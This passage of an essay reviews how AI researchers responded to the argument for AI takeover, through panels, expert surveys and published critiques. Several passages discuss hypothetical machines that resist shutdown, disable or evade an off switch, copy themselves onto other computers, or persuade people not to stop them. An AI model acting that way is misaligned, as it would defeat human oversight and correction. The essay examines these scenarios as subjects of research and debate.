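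Vinge, whose work had helped prompt the study, was much friendlier. He agreed with the panel that explicit AI research was only part of a larger human undertaking and that better collaboration tools were important. He thought the singularity differed from climate change because discussion of it was only partly about avoiding disaster, and because more and more people would join in, "mostly for happy reasons". He did not challenge the panel's scepticism in the reply or ask for its reasons.

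The interim report offers expert opinion against the takeover argument but no supporting reasons. That opinion deserves more weight than a newspaper quotation, because a reporter can telephone the three researchers most likely to dismiss the argument, whereas Horvitz assembled 25 people from many parts of the field, gave them the topic in advance and let them hear one another's objections. It is also stronger evidence that the view was common among established researchers. But the panelists conferred for months and could have influenced one another, so theirs are not 25 independent opinions.

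### McAllester's disagreement

At least one panelist strongly disagreed with the "overall" view in the chairs' summary. McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, expected an intelligence explosion. A Pittsburgh newspaper, quoted by Slate Star Codex, reported that he thought machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves, and that he called the result an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Someone who talked with him recorded that he would not commit to a date, but thought it could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. He described two milestones. The first was when people would converse easily with computers. The second, which he called the "AI Chain Reaction", was when a computer could improve itself and then repeat the process, the same idea as Good's intelligence explosion.

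Both accounts are second-hand, and neither records what McAllester said to the panel. He may have argued his case at Asilomar and lost, kept it to himself, or become more worried afterwards. On his blog he wrote that most academics in computer science "dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence", which suggests he knew he was in a minority. The requests for research on verification and on the meaning of "intelligence explosion" are what one would expect from him or someone who shared his views, but the chairs did not attribute proposals to individual members.

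A summary like this can be accurate and still hide serious disagreement. Suppose each of the 25 members had given a probability that an intelligence explosion would happen this century. The average would be 2% if all of them said 2%, but also if 24 said zero and one said 50%. These figures are invented, but the chairs could honestly have written "overall skepticism" in either case. In the second case, a reader would want to know what the one member had seen that the others had not, especially if he had led the work on the subject. A minority statement of a page or two would have shown outsiders whether the panel had a consensus or a dispute.

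### Selman's recollection

About five years later, Selman wrote in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel's members had generally felt developments in AI required careful study but no urgent action. He said that warnings about risk "came from outside AI" and that members had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

This is the closest either chair came to supplying the missing rationale, and it is mostly an assessment of the people giving the warnings. The panel's instructions had named Good's argument, and the argument's steps were in print, so the panel could check the reasoning and did not have to judge the warnings by their source. The description was also inaccurate if it covered everyone who was worried. Omohundro had taught computer science and done respected work on machine vision, and McAllester was a member of the panel. However, Selman was recalling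 a general feeling in the short form of a slide, so other members may have had better reasons that he left out.

Selman judged that by the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years of effort. Researchers had developed methods for planning, search and reasoning assuming that something else would supply information about the machine's surroundings. Stanley, the robot car from Thrun's team, had driven "blind" in 2005. Once systems began to see and hear, engineers could connect perception to these older methods. Selman also listed large sets of data labelled by people, commercial investment on a scale new to the field, and deep learning as causes.

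The history of deep learning is a problem for the panel's argument, which had taken reassurance from slow progress. Selman said the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but didn't work well until computers and datasets were several orders of magnitude larger. He admitted that the field had not predicted the advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. Arel had picked the right method in 2012, though he credited neuroscience rather than hardware and data, as Selman did.

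Every cause on Selman's list concerns the speed of progress, and none is a new argument about what goals a machine would have. If faster progress was enough to change researchers' minds, their earlier calm probably depended more on slow progress than on any objection to premise 4. This inference rests on a few slides, but it fits the interim report's remark about disappointing progress.

Selman still saw no agreement about what to do. In 1975 the biologists could reduce the danger with physical containment and a ban on certain experiments. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder, because the same methods run driverless cars and trading systems. He preferred to build safeguards into the machines, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor it while it runs.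 Provable limits require the verification research that the panel had recommended in 2009. Selman noted that the difficult part was describing new or unpredictable environments well enough to prove anything about them.

### From the panel to AI100

Horvitz found the panel's questions too large for one study, so he proposed a programme that would return to them for a century. Stanford University accepted it in 2014 as the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. Every five years, AI100 recruits a new group of experts to write a report. Sheila McIlraith, a member of the 2008 panel, now chairs the committee that oversees it.

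The first AI100 report, published in 2016, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Unlike the interim report of 2009, it gave a reason, which was that nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent or was likely to do so in the near future. This bears on premise 4, but it concerned only existing and near-future machines, as the word "imminent" implies, so Bostrom could have accepted it without giving up any of the five premises.

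A panel of twelve under Michael Wooldridge of Oxford published the third report in November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists its twelve main conclusions. The tenth begins "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", a change from 2009, when the chairs used science fiction to characterize the fear of losing control. The panel didn't specify which risks in that sentence. Other conclusions, none of which endorses the takeover argument, concern the military use of AI in active conflicts, fabricated photographs and recordings, and cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, the panel saw a major risk of abuse and a way that powerful AI systems might cause real harm.

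The 2026 panel was much less confident about the pace of progress than the 2009 panel. It concluded that few people had predicted the state of AI even five years ahead. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) announced a talk by Wooldridge on why "the field's own insiders" had underestimated how far they could get by enlarging the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), the panel thought that developers were running short of fresh, high-quality data and that computing power for the largest models cost too much, so it expected the next gains to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time for each system to reason. It also warned that its report would be out of date by the time people read it.

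## Surveys and written interviews of researchers

Horvitz picked the members of the AAAI panel, and reporters picked the researchers they telephoned. People who took the risk seriously also hand-picked the researchers they listed. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) recommended Scott Alexander's article on concerned researchers, whom he had chosen for their prestige. Such lists don't show how many equally prestigious colleagues disagreed. A survey can show this if enough of the relevant researchers reply and the question addresses the view at issue.

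Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked about takeover as early as 1972, in the poll discussed earlier that also asked computer scientists when human-level AI would arrive. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes his short account of the results. About half of the respondents thought the risk of an eventual machine "takeover" negligible, most of the others thought it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie did not record how many people skipped the question, so the split is only a rough guide.

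Müller and Bostrom also obtained unpublished votes from the field's fiftieth-anniversary conference, held at Dartmouth College in 2006. Of 123 participants, 41% thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence", and another 41% thought they never would. A takeover would not require a machine that simulates every aspect of human intelligence, but a researcher who told a reporter in 2014 that such machines were remote was expressing a view that most of the participants had held in 2006.

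### Kruel's interviews

The blogger Alexander Kruel began emailing questions to researchers in 2011 for the forum LessWrong. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the series to 2011–2013, while *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, says it probably ended in 2012. AI Impacts counted 37 interviewees. Kruel asked them to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming no global catastrophe. Twenty people gave all three dates, and the medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070.

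These dates are early, and they leave out anyone who rejected the question. Kruel's choice of people also matters, because ten of the 27 interviewees whose forecasts were detailed enough for AI Impacts to classify worked on artificial general intelligence, a small part of the field in 2011. The response rate is unknown because nobody has published how many people he wrote to.

His other main question was about the probability of human extinction from "badly done AI", which he defined as general AI that could modify itself and was not provably safe. Most respondents seem to have found extinction implausible, according to AI Impacts, but their reasons differed a good deal.

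Pat Hayes, a longtime researcher on how machines represent knowledge, answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." He saw no reason to expect a manufactured system to have any emotional attitude to people, or a lust for power, unless someone deliberately built one in. This is the anthropomorphism objection, and it leaves unanswered an argument that does not involve emotion. But Hayes also described the superintelligent machine he imagined, an unworldly "boffin" that answers questions and has no aims of its own. This is a reason to doubt premise 4, and it came three years before Etzioni's calculator example. The possibility that someone might build a different kind of machine weakens both arguments.

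William Uther argued against premise 2. He wrote that a laboratory with fifty researchers is arguably smarter than any one person, and asked why laboratories had not designed ever smarter laboratories in a runaway process. He also suggested that people might already be close to the best problem-solvers possible with their resources. The comparison is a useful warning about diminishing returns. However, a laboratory cannot copy its best researcher a thousand times or redesign her brain, and Good's argument was about machines that could do such things. Uther also wrote that it "isn't hard to build in an 'off' switch", but this does not address Omohundro's point that a capable machine may have a reason to guard the switch. He still thought the problem was worth having a few researchers work on.

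Pei Wang, who was trying to build general AI himself, gave an even chance of it being built by 2030. He objected to Kruel's demand for proof of safety, comparing it to asking the Wright brothers to prove aeroplanes safe before building one. He expected an adaptive system's behaviour to depend heavily on its experience, so he thought people would have to educate it to be friendly. The Wright comparison is a good objection to the version of premise 5 in which researchers prove everything beforehand, but it is weaker against early work on safety in general. The Wrights could crash and try again, but if a takeover is lasting, as the argument supposes, there may be no second attempt.

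Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founding researchers, put the risk of extinction this century at 0.01%, but that figure alone would wrongly suggest that he dismissed the danger. He also gave a 50% chance that by 2050 machines would do about 80% of human jobs as well as people or better, and a 90% chance that such a machine would make itself vastly superhuman within five years. He did not explain how these figures fit together. He recommended starting safety work at once with slightly more money than it had, and spending much more as general AI approached.

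Answers to the question about extinction also did not necessarily show whether respondents expected a takeover, since someone could give a low probability of extinction and a very high one of losing control. Michael Dyer told Kruel that humans were certain to lose their dominance, and would avoid extinction only if "our robot masters" decided to keep some of them.

In *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, the research institute IIIM introduced the answers of two of the 37 interviewees, Kristinn Thórisson and John Laird, as having helped to dispel misconceptions. Readers could easily get a calmer impression from these two than from the interviews as a whole.

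### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a more systematic survey in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents by what year the chance that it existed would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They also asked how likely superintelligence would be within two years of that point and within thirty, and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be.

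They sent the questions to four groups, and the table shows why the groups' answers should be considered separately. The dates and the chances of superintelligence are medians, and the outcome figures are averages.

| Group | Replies | 50% chance of human-level AI by | Superintelligence within 30 years after that | Outcome bad or extremely bad | Extremely bad alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 35% | 18% |
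| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 19% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 31% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom put the bottom row in their abstract, but it is the least useful for judging the field. More than two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who ran his own survey, complained in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts. He observed that the general-intelligence group had been the keenest to reply and typically predicted the earliest dates.

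The row for the most-cited authors is much better evidence, and it doesn't support the press dismissals either. Their median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024 and a 90% chance by 2070. On average, they put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in five. That is not their probability of takeover, because "on balance bad" could also mean mass unemployment or war, and the question assumed that human-level AI would exist. Even the 8% they gave for "existential catastrophe" covers more than takeover.

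Seventy-one of the hundred most-cited authors did not reply, and they may have been more sceptical than those who did. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote talk at the philosophy conference, refused, saying "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, 17 of them from the most-cited group, and got three more answers. Two came from most-cited authors, and both gave earlier dates than their group's average, but two answers are too few to show what the rest of the 71 thought.

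If all 71 who did not reply had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at zero, the average across the hundred would fall from 21% to about 6%, and the average for existential catastrophe from 8% to a little over 2%. Even under this assumption, the most extreme a sceptic could make, the remaining risk would be hard to call negligible.

Another weakness of Müller and Bostrom's survey is that it gave respondents no argument to assess. If two researchers both wrote 5% for "extremely bad", one might have been thinking of Bostrom's reasoning and the other of *The Terminator*.

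### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni used a new poll to dispute these results in MIT Technology Review, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". AAAI had sent one question on his behalf to 193 researchers it had honoured as fellows, and 80 (41%) replied. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when people would achieve it.

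None of Etzioni's respondents chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to twenty-five years, 67.5% chose more than twenty-five years, and 25% chose never. His sample of senior researchers was better than Müller and Bostrom's, with a higher response rate and nearly three times as many replies as they had from the most-cited authors. He called anything more than twenty-five years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded that respondents who chose that answer or "never" did not see superintelligence as a threat.

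In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken part and ticked "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known worried researchers as unworried. Bostrom would probably have given the same answer, since he had written that the expert surveys did not put enough probability on late dates. In his book, he explicitly did not assume that a breakthrough was near. He argued that superintelligence could be very harmful and that people should start work well in advance, and Etzioni's poll had no bearing on either claim.

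This criticism is correct. The question also grouped very different views under one answer. A fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within twenty-five years would most naturally have ticked "more than 25 years", and so would one who saw no chance before the year 3000. The results would have been the same if all 54 people who chose that answer had held the first view.

Dafoe and Russell were less careful with their own numbers. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied to Bostrom saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, but did not mention that only 29 had replied, so "more than half" could be as few as fifteen people. They also suggested that Etzioni could have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", though someone who expects superintelligence in a thousand years may not think it inevitable.

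The two surveys are compatible. The most-cited authors gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2050, and an even chance of superintelligence within the following thirty years. Most people with those views would have chosen "more than 25 years" in 2016. Etzioni replied in November that the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied, and that his own article had offered "unique data" on the risk, although the data covered only when superintelligence might arrive. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

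### Russell's argument on a questionnaire

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing what researchers thought of the argument itself. In May and June 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's content, so people with strong views about takeover had no special reason to reply.

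The questionnaire included an excerpt from Russell's Edge comment. Russell set aside "spooky emergent consciousness" and argued that a machine's objective may not match human values, which are hard to specify. He added that a sufficiently capable system will try to stay in operation and acquire resources. The excerpt thus gave both halves of premise 4 in the words of a leading proponent. Respondents then had to say whether the argument pointed at an important problem.

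Only 11% answered that it was not a real problem, and another 19% that it was not an important one. The other 70% thought it at least moderately important: 31% chose "moderately important", 34% "important" and 5% "among the most important problems in the field".

The next question was how valuable it is to work on this problem now, compared with other problems in the field. Here 63% answered less valuable or much less valuable, 28% as valuable, and about 8% more valuable.

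This survey comes closest to directly testing engagement with the case for concern. Its respondents read the case before judging it, whereas people in the other surveys had to remember or imagine it, and many may have remembered a headline. Grace and her colleagues also separated three questions that Ng and Etzioni had tended to conflate: when advanced AI will arrive, whether it poses a real problem, and whether to work on that problem now. Respondents could therefore reject premise 5 without appearing to reject premise 4, and many did.

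The survey is still not a full test of whether respondents engaged with the argument, because they only ticked boxes and gave no reasons. The 11% may have had excellent objections or none. The excerpt came without a reply from a critic, and it carried the name of a man whose textbook many respondents had probably studied. Some may have been thinking of a badly specified objective in an advertising system rather than a machine that nobody can switch off. The percentages also come from a random subset of the sample, whose size Grace and colleagues do not give beside the results. The 1.4% who chose "much more valuable" could be one person out of about seventy. With a group that small, the margin of error on the 63% would be about eleven points either way, so support for the priority objection could be only a bare majority.

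Prominent researchers were also less likely to reply. Respondents averaged about 2,700 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,500 citations and 11.1 years in a sample of those who did not respond. Neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates respondents gave, but the paper does not show whether either predicted opinions of Russell's argument. So the survey is better evidence about ordinary machine-learning researchers than about the famous ones reporters quoted.

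The sponsors also had a point of view. Grace and two of her co-authors were affiliated with Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and the Future of Life Institute helped fund the work. That is a reason to check the questions' wording, which is public, but the wording alone seems unlikely to have produced a 70% majority.

### What the other answers add

The 2016 respondents found the intelligence explosion argument much less convincing than Russell's worry about goals. Half put the chance that the explosion argument was broadly correct at 40% or lower, and only 29% put it above 60%. Many of them must therefore have thought that badly chosen goals were a real problem without expecting machines to improve themselves rapidly. Critics who concentrated on the explosion were disputing the part of the case that researchers in the field already doubted.

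The dates respondents gave depended heavily on the wording of the question. On average, they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Others were asked a logically similar question, when machines could take over every occupation, and their figure was 122 years. Scott Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, thought this made it hard to believe that researchers had a firm opinion at all. Answers also varied by region. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform people in 30 years, and those with one from North America expected it in 74, so a reporter who interviewed only American-trained researchers would have heard later dates than the field as a whole would give.

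Nearly half of the respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimizing the risks of AI, and about an eighth wanted less. This is compatible with 63% thinking Russell's problem less valuable to work on than others. Very few people worked on it in 2016, so a respondent could think it less valuable than the average problem in machine learning and still want more work on it.

Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, suspected that the respondents were being less reasonable, like people who agree that they ought to give their spare money to the poor but don't, because it would be a lot of work and make them look weird. He estimated that about 14% accepted that AI might come soon, become superintelligent quickly and be hostile, but only 5% called the problem one of the field's most important. He multiplied the shares who accepted each claim to get the 14%,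 which assumes that the answers were unrelated, as he partly admitted. He also counted people who had ticked "moderately important" as expecting hostile machines. His explanation may fit some respondents, but the priority objection fits the same answers without assuming that anyone was embarrassed.

### Surveys after 2016

Opinion moved slowly at first. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machine-learning researchers first surveyed in 2019 gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, about the same as in 2016. Those who answered in both years moved their estimate later, from 2062 to 2076. Both groups answered before modern chatbots existed. The 2019 questions were also worded differently, so small changes mean little.

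In late 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger group for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%, from researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. On the question closest to the 2016 one, the median was still 5%, so the typical respondent expected these machines sooner than before but was no more pessimistic about the result. These answers are also three years old and predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

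In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts which AI safety concepts they knew. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the second half of premise 4, although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with these concepts.

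Field's result is consistent with the suspicion that some dismissals came from people who had never encountered the argument, but it does not prove this. People who find a subject silly do not read about it, so lack of concern could cause the ignorance. A researcher may also know the idea without knowing the term, since anyone who has thought about a robot and its off-switch has encountered instrumental convergence. The 111 respondents volunteered for a questionnaire on AI safety, so they are unlikely to be typical. Still, the term was only a few years old in 2014, so researchers are unlikely to have known it better then than in 2025.

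### How typical the dismissals were

The researchers quoted in the press were most representative of their field in their views on priorities. Ng said that he did not work on evil AI because other problems were more pressing, and most of his colleagues probably agreed. On timing, LeCun's "few decades" was typical, but Ng's hundreds or thousands of years and Brooks's centuries were far longer than the estimates Müller and Bostrom had received from most of the top-cited authors they surveyed.

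The quotations were misleading about researchers' views of the argument itself. If a reporter in 2016 had phoned three of Grace's respondents at random and read them Russell's excerpt, the chance that all three would have called the problem unreal or unimportant is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%. The chance that all three would have called work on it less valuable than other work is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or 25%. A random sample could therefore easily have produced an article with three researchers who would rather work on something else, but finding three who saw no real problem would have taken either unusual luck or a different question. Reporters in 2014 and 2015 usually did ask a different question, about killer robots.

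No one asked a broad sample of researchers about Russell's argument before 2016, and by then the public dispute may have changed some minds. In 2013, before *Superintelligence* and Musk's warnings, the most-cited authors gave average estimates for good and bad outcomes that were close to the medians machine-learning researchers gave in 2016, which suggests that the dispute had not changed very many minds.

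## Longer critiques by researchers who addressed the argument

The 2016 survey did not record its sceptical respondents' objections to Russell's argument. In three longer pieces from 2014 and 2015, computer scientists explained their own objections. Ernest Davis reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Eric Horvitz, who had led its 2009 panel, wrote for *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. Michael Littman wrote for the news site Live Science. All three pieces cited Bostrom's book and gave at least one reason against a premise of the takeover argument.

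### Davis on intelligence and power

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought Bostrom's survey of possible routes to superintelligence was the best he had seen, but he found serious flaws in the rest of the book. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) first objected that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity that could grow almost without limit. Bostrom relied heavily on this simplification in expecting a quick step from human to superhuman intelligence (premise 2). Yet nobody has a useful measure of intelligence across animals, so nobody knows how it depends on brain size or speed. Davis added that extra speed only saves time, because a machine can do everything that one ten times as fast can do if it has ten times as long.

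Davis also doubted premise 3, that this much capability confers power. Bostrom had observed that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans an enormous gain in power. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be to us as we are to mice, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like "an elephant to a mouse".

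In MIRI's reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, Rob Bensinger considered the review one of the more substantive critiques of the institute's core assumptions. But he complained that Davis had exaggerated Bostrom's claims, since Bostrom never said that general intelligence would be easy to build or would make a machine omnipotent. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed, writing in *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* that Davis had not significantly misrepresented Bostrom.

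Bensinger used a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers to show that the argument does not need a single measure of intelligence. In this version, people may build systems that program better than they do, those systems may build others that program better still, and other reasoning abilities may improve along with programming. This answers Davis's complaint about measurement, but it assumes that a machine that becomes much better at programming also becomes much better at, say, strategy or persuasion. Bensinger listed this among the questions on which Bostrom's forecast depends.

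On speed, Bensinger replied that saving time is exactly the advantage that worried Bostrom. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 250,000 years in three months. But most science also requires experiments, and faster thinking does not speed those up. Suppose thinking takes up a share *p* of a research project and waiting the rest. If the thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. With *s* at a million, the project goes only about twice as fast if *p* is one half, and about a hundred times as fast if *p* is 99%. Bensinger conceded the point in a footnote about a breakthrough that first requires a massive particle accelerator.

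Davis's objection to premise 3 therefore remains unresolved. He was right that brain sizes do not show how much power a superintelligence would have, as was Bensinger that differences among mammals are a poor guide to machines with engineered advantages. Davis was less convincing when he attacked "virtual omnipotence", because a takeover does not require it, just as humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being omnipotent.

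### Davis on ethics and the off switch

Davis's most original objection was to premise 4. Bostrom had argued that programmers would ultimately have to define moral terms in the machine's code, a task he thought worthy of some of the next generation's best mathematicians. Davis thought understanding ethics as people do was one of the easier problems in AI. He argued that a machine able to manipulate people, as Bostrom feared, would need to know what they consider moral, because seeming completely amoral is a great disadvantage in manipulating others. Davis could not see why it would be technically difficult to make a machine with this knowledge behave accordingly.

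Davis proposed that designers choose some admirable people, all of them dead so that the machine could not manipulate their preferences. The designers would tell the machine not to do anything most of those people would have seriously disapproved of. He thought this rule would be enough to stop a machine from exterminating or enslaving us, though he did not present it as moral philosophy or as a guide to everyday decisions.

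Bensinger answered that a machine could understand human morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. He also saw a problem with when to install the rule. If designers install it before the machine is intelligent, they have to define "preferences" in code themselves and may get it wrong. If they wait until the machine can work out what the rule means, they need an earlier safeguard to make sure it answers honestly.

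The first half of Davis's claim has held up well. Chatbots can now describe fairly well what most people would condemn, without programmers having to define the moral terms for them. The second half is undecided, because a system may describe a rule correctly without following it, and Davis did not explain how an instruction becomes the machine's goal. His rule also depends on who chooses the admirable people. He wrote that he would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, "or for that matter by 1700 morality", than with one that worked out its own. Many respected people in 1700 accepted slavery, one of the outcomes the rule should prevent.

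Davis also wanted every machine to have an off switch that it could not block. He suggested sealing a device inside the robot that cuts the power when it receives a signal, or sets off a small grenade. Russell's coffee-fetching robot has a reason to disable its switch, but this only partly answers Davis, because he designed the device for machines inclined to do that. The machine would also need a way around the device. A robot in a locked room may have none, while software that can copy itself onto other computers may have several. Either might also persuade the person with the trigger not to use it.

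The objection therefore holds for machines whose builders keep them contained, but it does not show that every builder will. Davis admitted that a foolish or malicious person might create a superintelligence that controls its own off switch. He said he had no objection to restrictions that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, which few people on Bostrom's side were asking for in 2014.

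### Dietterich and Horvitz on loss of control

Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) spent most of *Rise of Concerns About AI* on five nearer risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, badly specified instructions, awkward transfers of control between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. They called the risk of bad instructions the "Sorcerer's Apprentice". For example, a passenger might tell a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible, and the car might drive at 125 miles an hour. They added that many scenarios of out-of-control superintelligence are variations on this theme, which fairly summarizes half of premise 4. Unlike many researchers quoted in the press, they did not describe the fear as one of malicious robots.

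As a remedy, they proposed that AI systems must work out what people intend, ask for directions when unsure and always remain open to feedback. This describes how a safe system would behave but does not explain how to keep a very capable system behaving that way. The article does not discuss self-preservation or acquiring resources, the other half of premise 4.

Dietterich and Horvitz discussed the intelligence explosion in three sentences. After describing the idea and citing Good, they acknowledged that nobody had explored the possibility deeply in formal work, but wrote that such a process "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on algorithms for learning and reasoning. This is a reason to doubt premise 2. They did not call an explosion impossible, however, and allowed that self-design and optimization "might still lead to significant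 jumps in competencies".

They also wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating the loss of control of machine intelligence "via any pathway", even if they judge the risk very small and far in the future. A system in charge of large weapons or much of the world's financial markets could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent. They thought near-term work was more important but asked for deeper study of whether superintelligence could lead to even temporary losses of control. They thus accepted premise 5 and disagreed with Bostrom mainly about how much of the field's effort the problem deserved.

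Dietterich explained the point about complexity much better in a short essay, *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015). He argued that an explosion would not happen by accident, because a system would have to repeat four steps: conduct experiments, discover new simplifying structures in the world, use them to design better computers and algorithms, and give the resulting machines the autonomy and resources to do the same. The simplifying structures matter because the computation needed to solve most interesting problems grows exponentially with their size unless someone finds a shortcut.

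He accepted that the shortcuts might not run out. Few computer scientists, he wrote, would claim that their research had reached its limits, so "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion". He argued that people should intervene at the last step by limiting the resources and autonomy that any automated designer can pass on to the machines it designs. He thought this would be easy in practice because engineers do it every day when they test new devices. This is good advice, but the systems those engineers were testing in 2015 could not plan a way around the limits.

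### Littman and the limits of computation

Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, used the same theory to reach a much stronger conclusion. His article, *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future (Op-Ed)*, first appeared on 28 January 2015, according to his university's reprint (Littman, 2015). In it, he summarized Bostrom's book as a story in three parts: steady progress, an intelligence explosion, and the victory of a single superintelligence. He accepted the first part but wrote that the second "demonstrably violates what we know of computer science and natural intelligence".

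Littman argued that faster computers require factories as well as ingenuity, that their production costs rise exponentially, and that physics limits the speed of a transistor. He also said that most computational problems we associate with human intelligence are "NP-complete". Computer scientists generally believe that no program can solve all cases of such a problem quickly as the cases get larger. People manage, Littman said, because "we cheat", using simplified mental models that sacrifice accuracy. He also thought it logically impossible for a computer to simulate reality both accurately and faster than reality itself.

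Littman's article is careless in places. He wrote that the idea of an intelligence explosion arises from Moore's Law, the observation that computers get exponentially faster. Good's argument, which MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* repeats, starts from machines that are better than people at designing machines. Littman also gave factoring as an example of an NP-complete problem, though nobody has shown that it is one and most specialists doubt it. And weather forecasters simulate part of reality faster than it unfolds, accurately enough to be useful.

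The point about complexity is more serious, but Littman's own account of human thinking best answers it. If people get by with shortcuts, machines can too, and theirs may be better. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that robots would not have to solve arbitrary hard problems to defeat humanity, but would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us. Complexity theory describes exact solutions and worst cases, and a slightly worse solution can take far less computation to find. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is the standard example of a hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the best possible length.

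Better algorithms can also let a computer solve much larger problems, even if the number of steps still grows exponentially. In answers to Kruel, published as *QA with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman described a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Trying every combination for a puzzle with *n* variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, but researchers had reduced this to *c*ⁿ with smaller and smaller values of *c*. If *c* falls from 2 to 1.3, a computer that could handle 60 variables can handle about 158 in the same number of steps.

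Complexity may nonetheless slow self-improvement. The writer Ramez Naam, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* also quotes, argued that almost any non-linear increase in the difficulty of improving intelligence would prevent a runaway. Suppose that designing a machine of intelligence *I* takes *I*² units of work, and that a designer of intelligence *I* does 4*I* units in one project. A human team with an intelligence of 1 builds a machine with an intelligence of 2. That machine does 8 units of work in the next project and builds a successor with an intelligence of √8, or about 2.8. The table continues the series and adds two variations with the same difficulty. In one, each machine adds its work to all the work done before. In the other, each machine starts afresh but has twice its predecessor's computing power, so it does twice as much work as its predecessor would at the same intelligence.

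| Assumption | Human team | 1st machine | 2nd machine | 3rd machine | 4th machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each design starts afresh | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Each design builds on the last | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Starts afresh, computing power doubles | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

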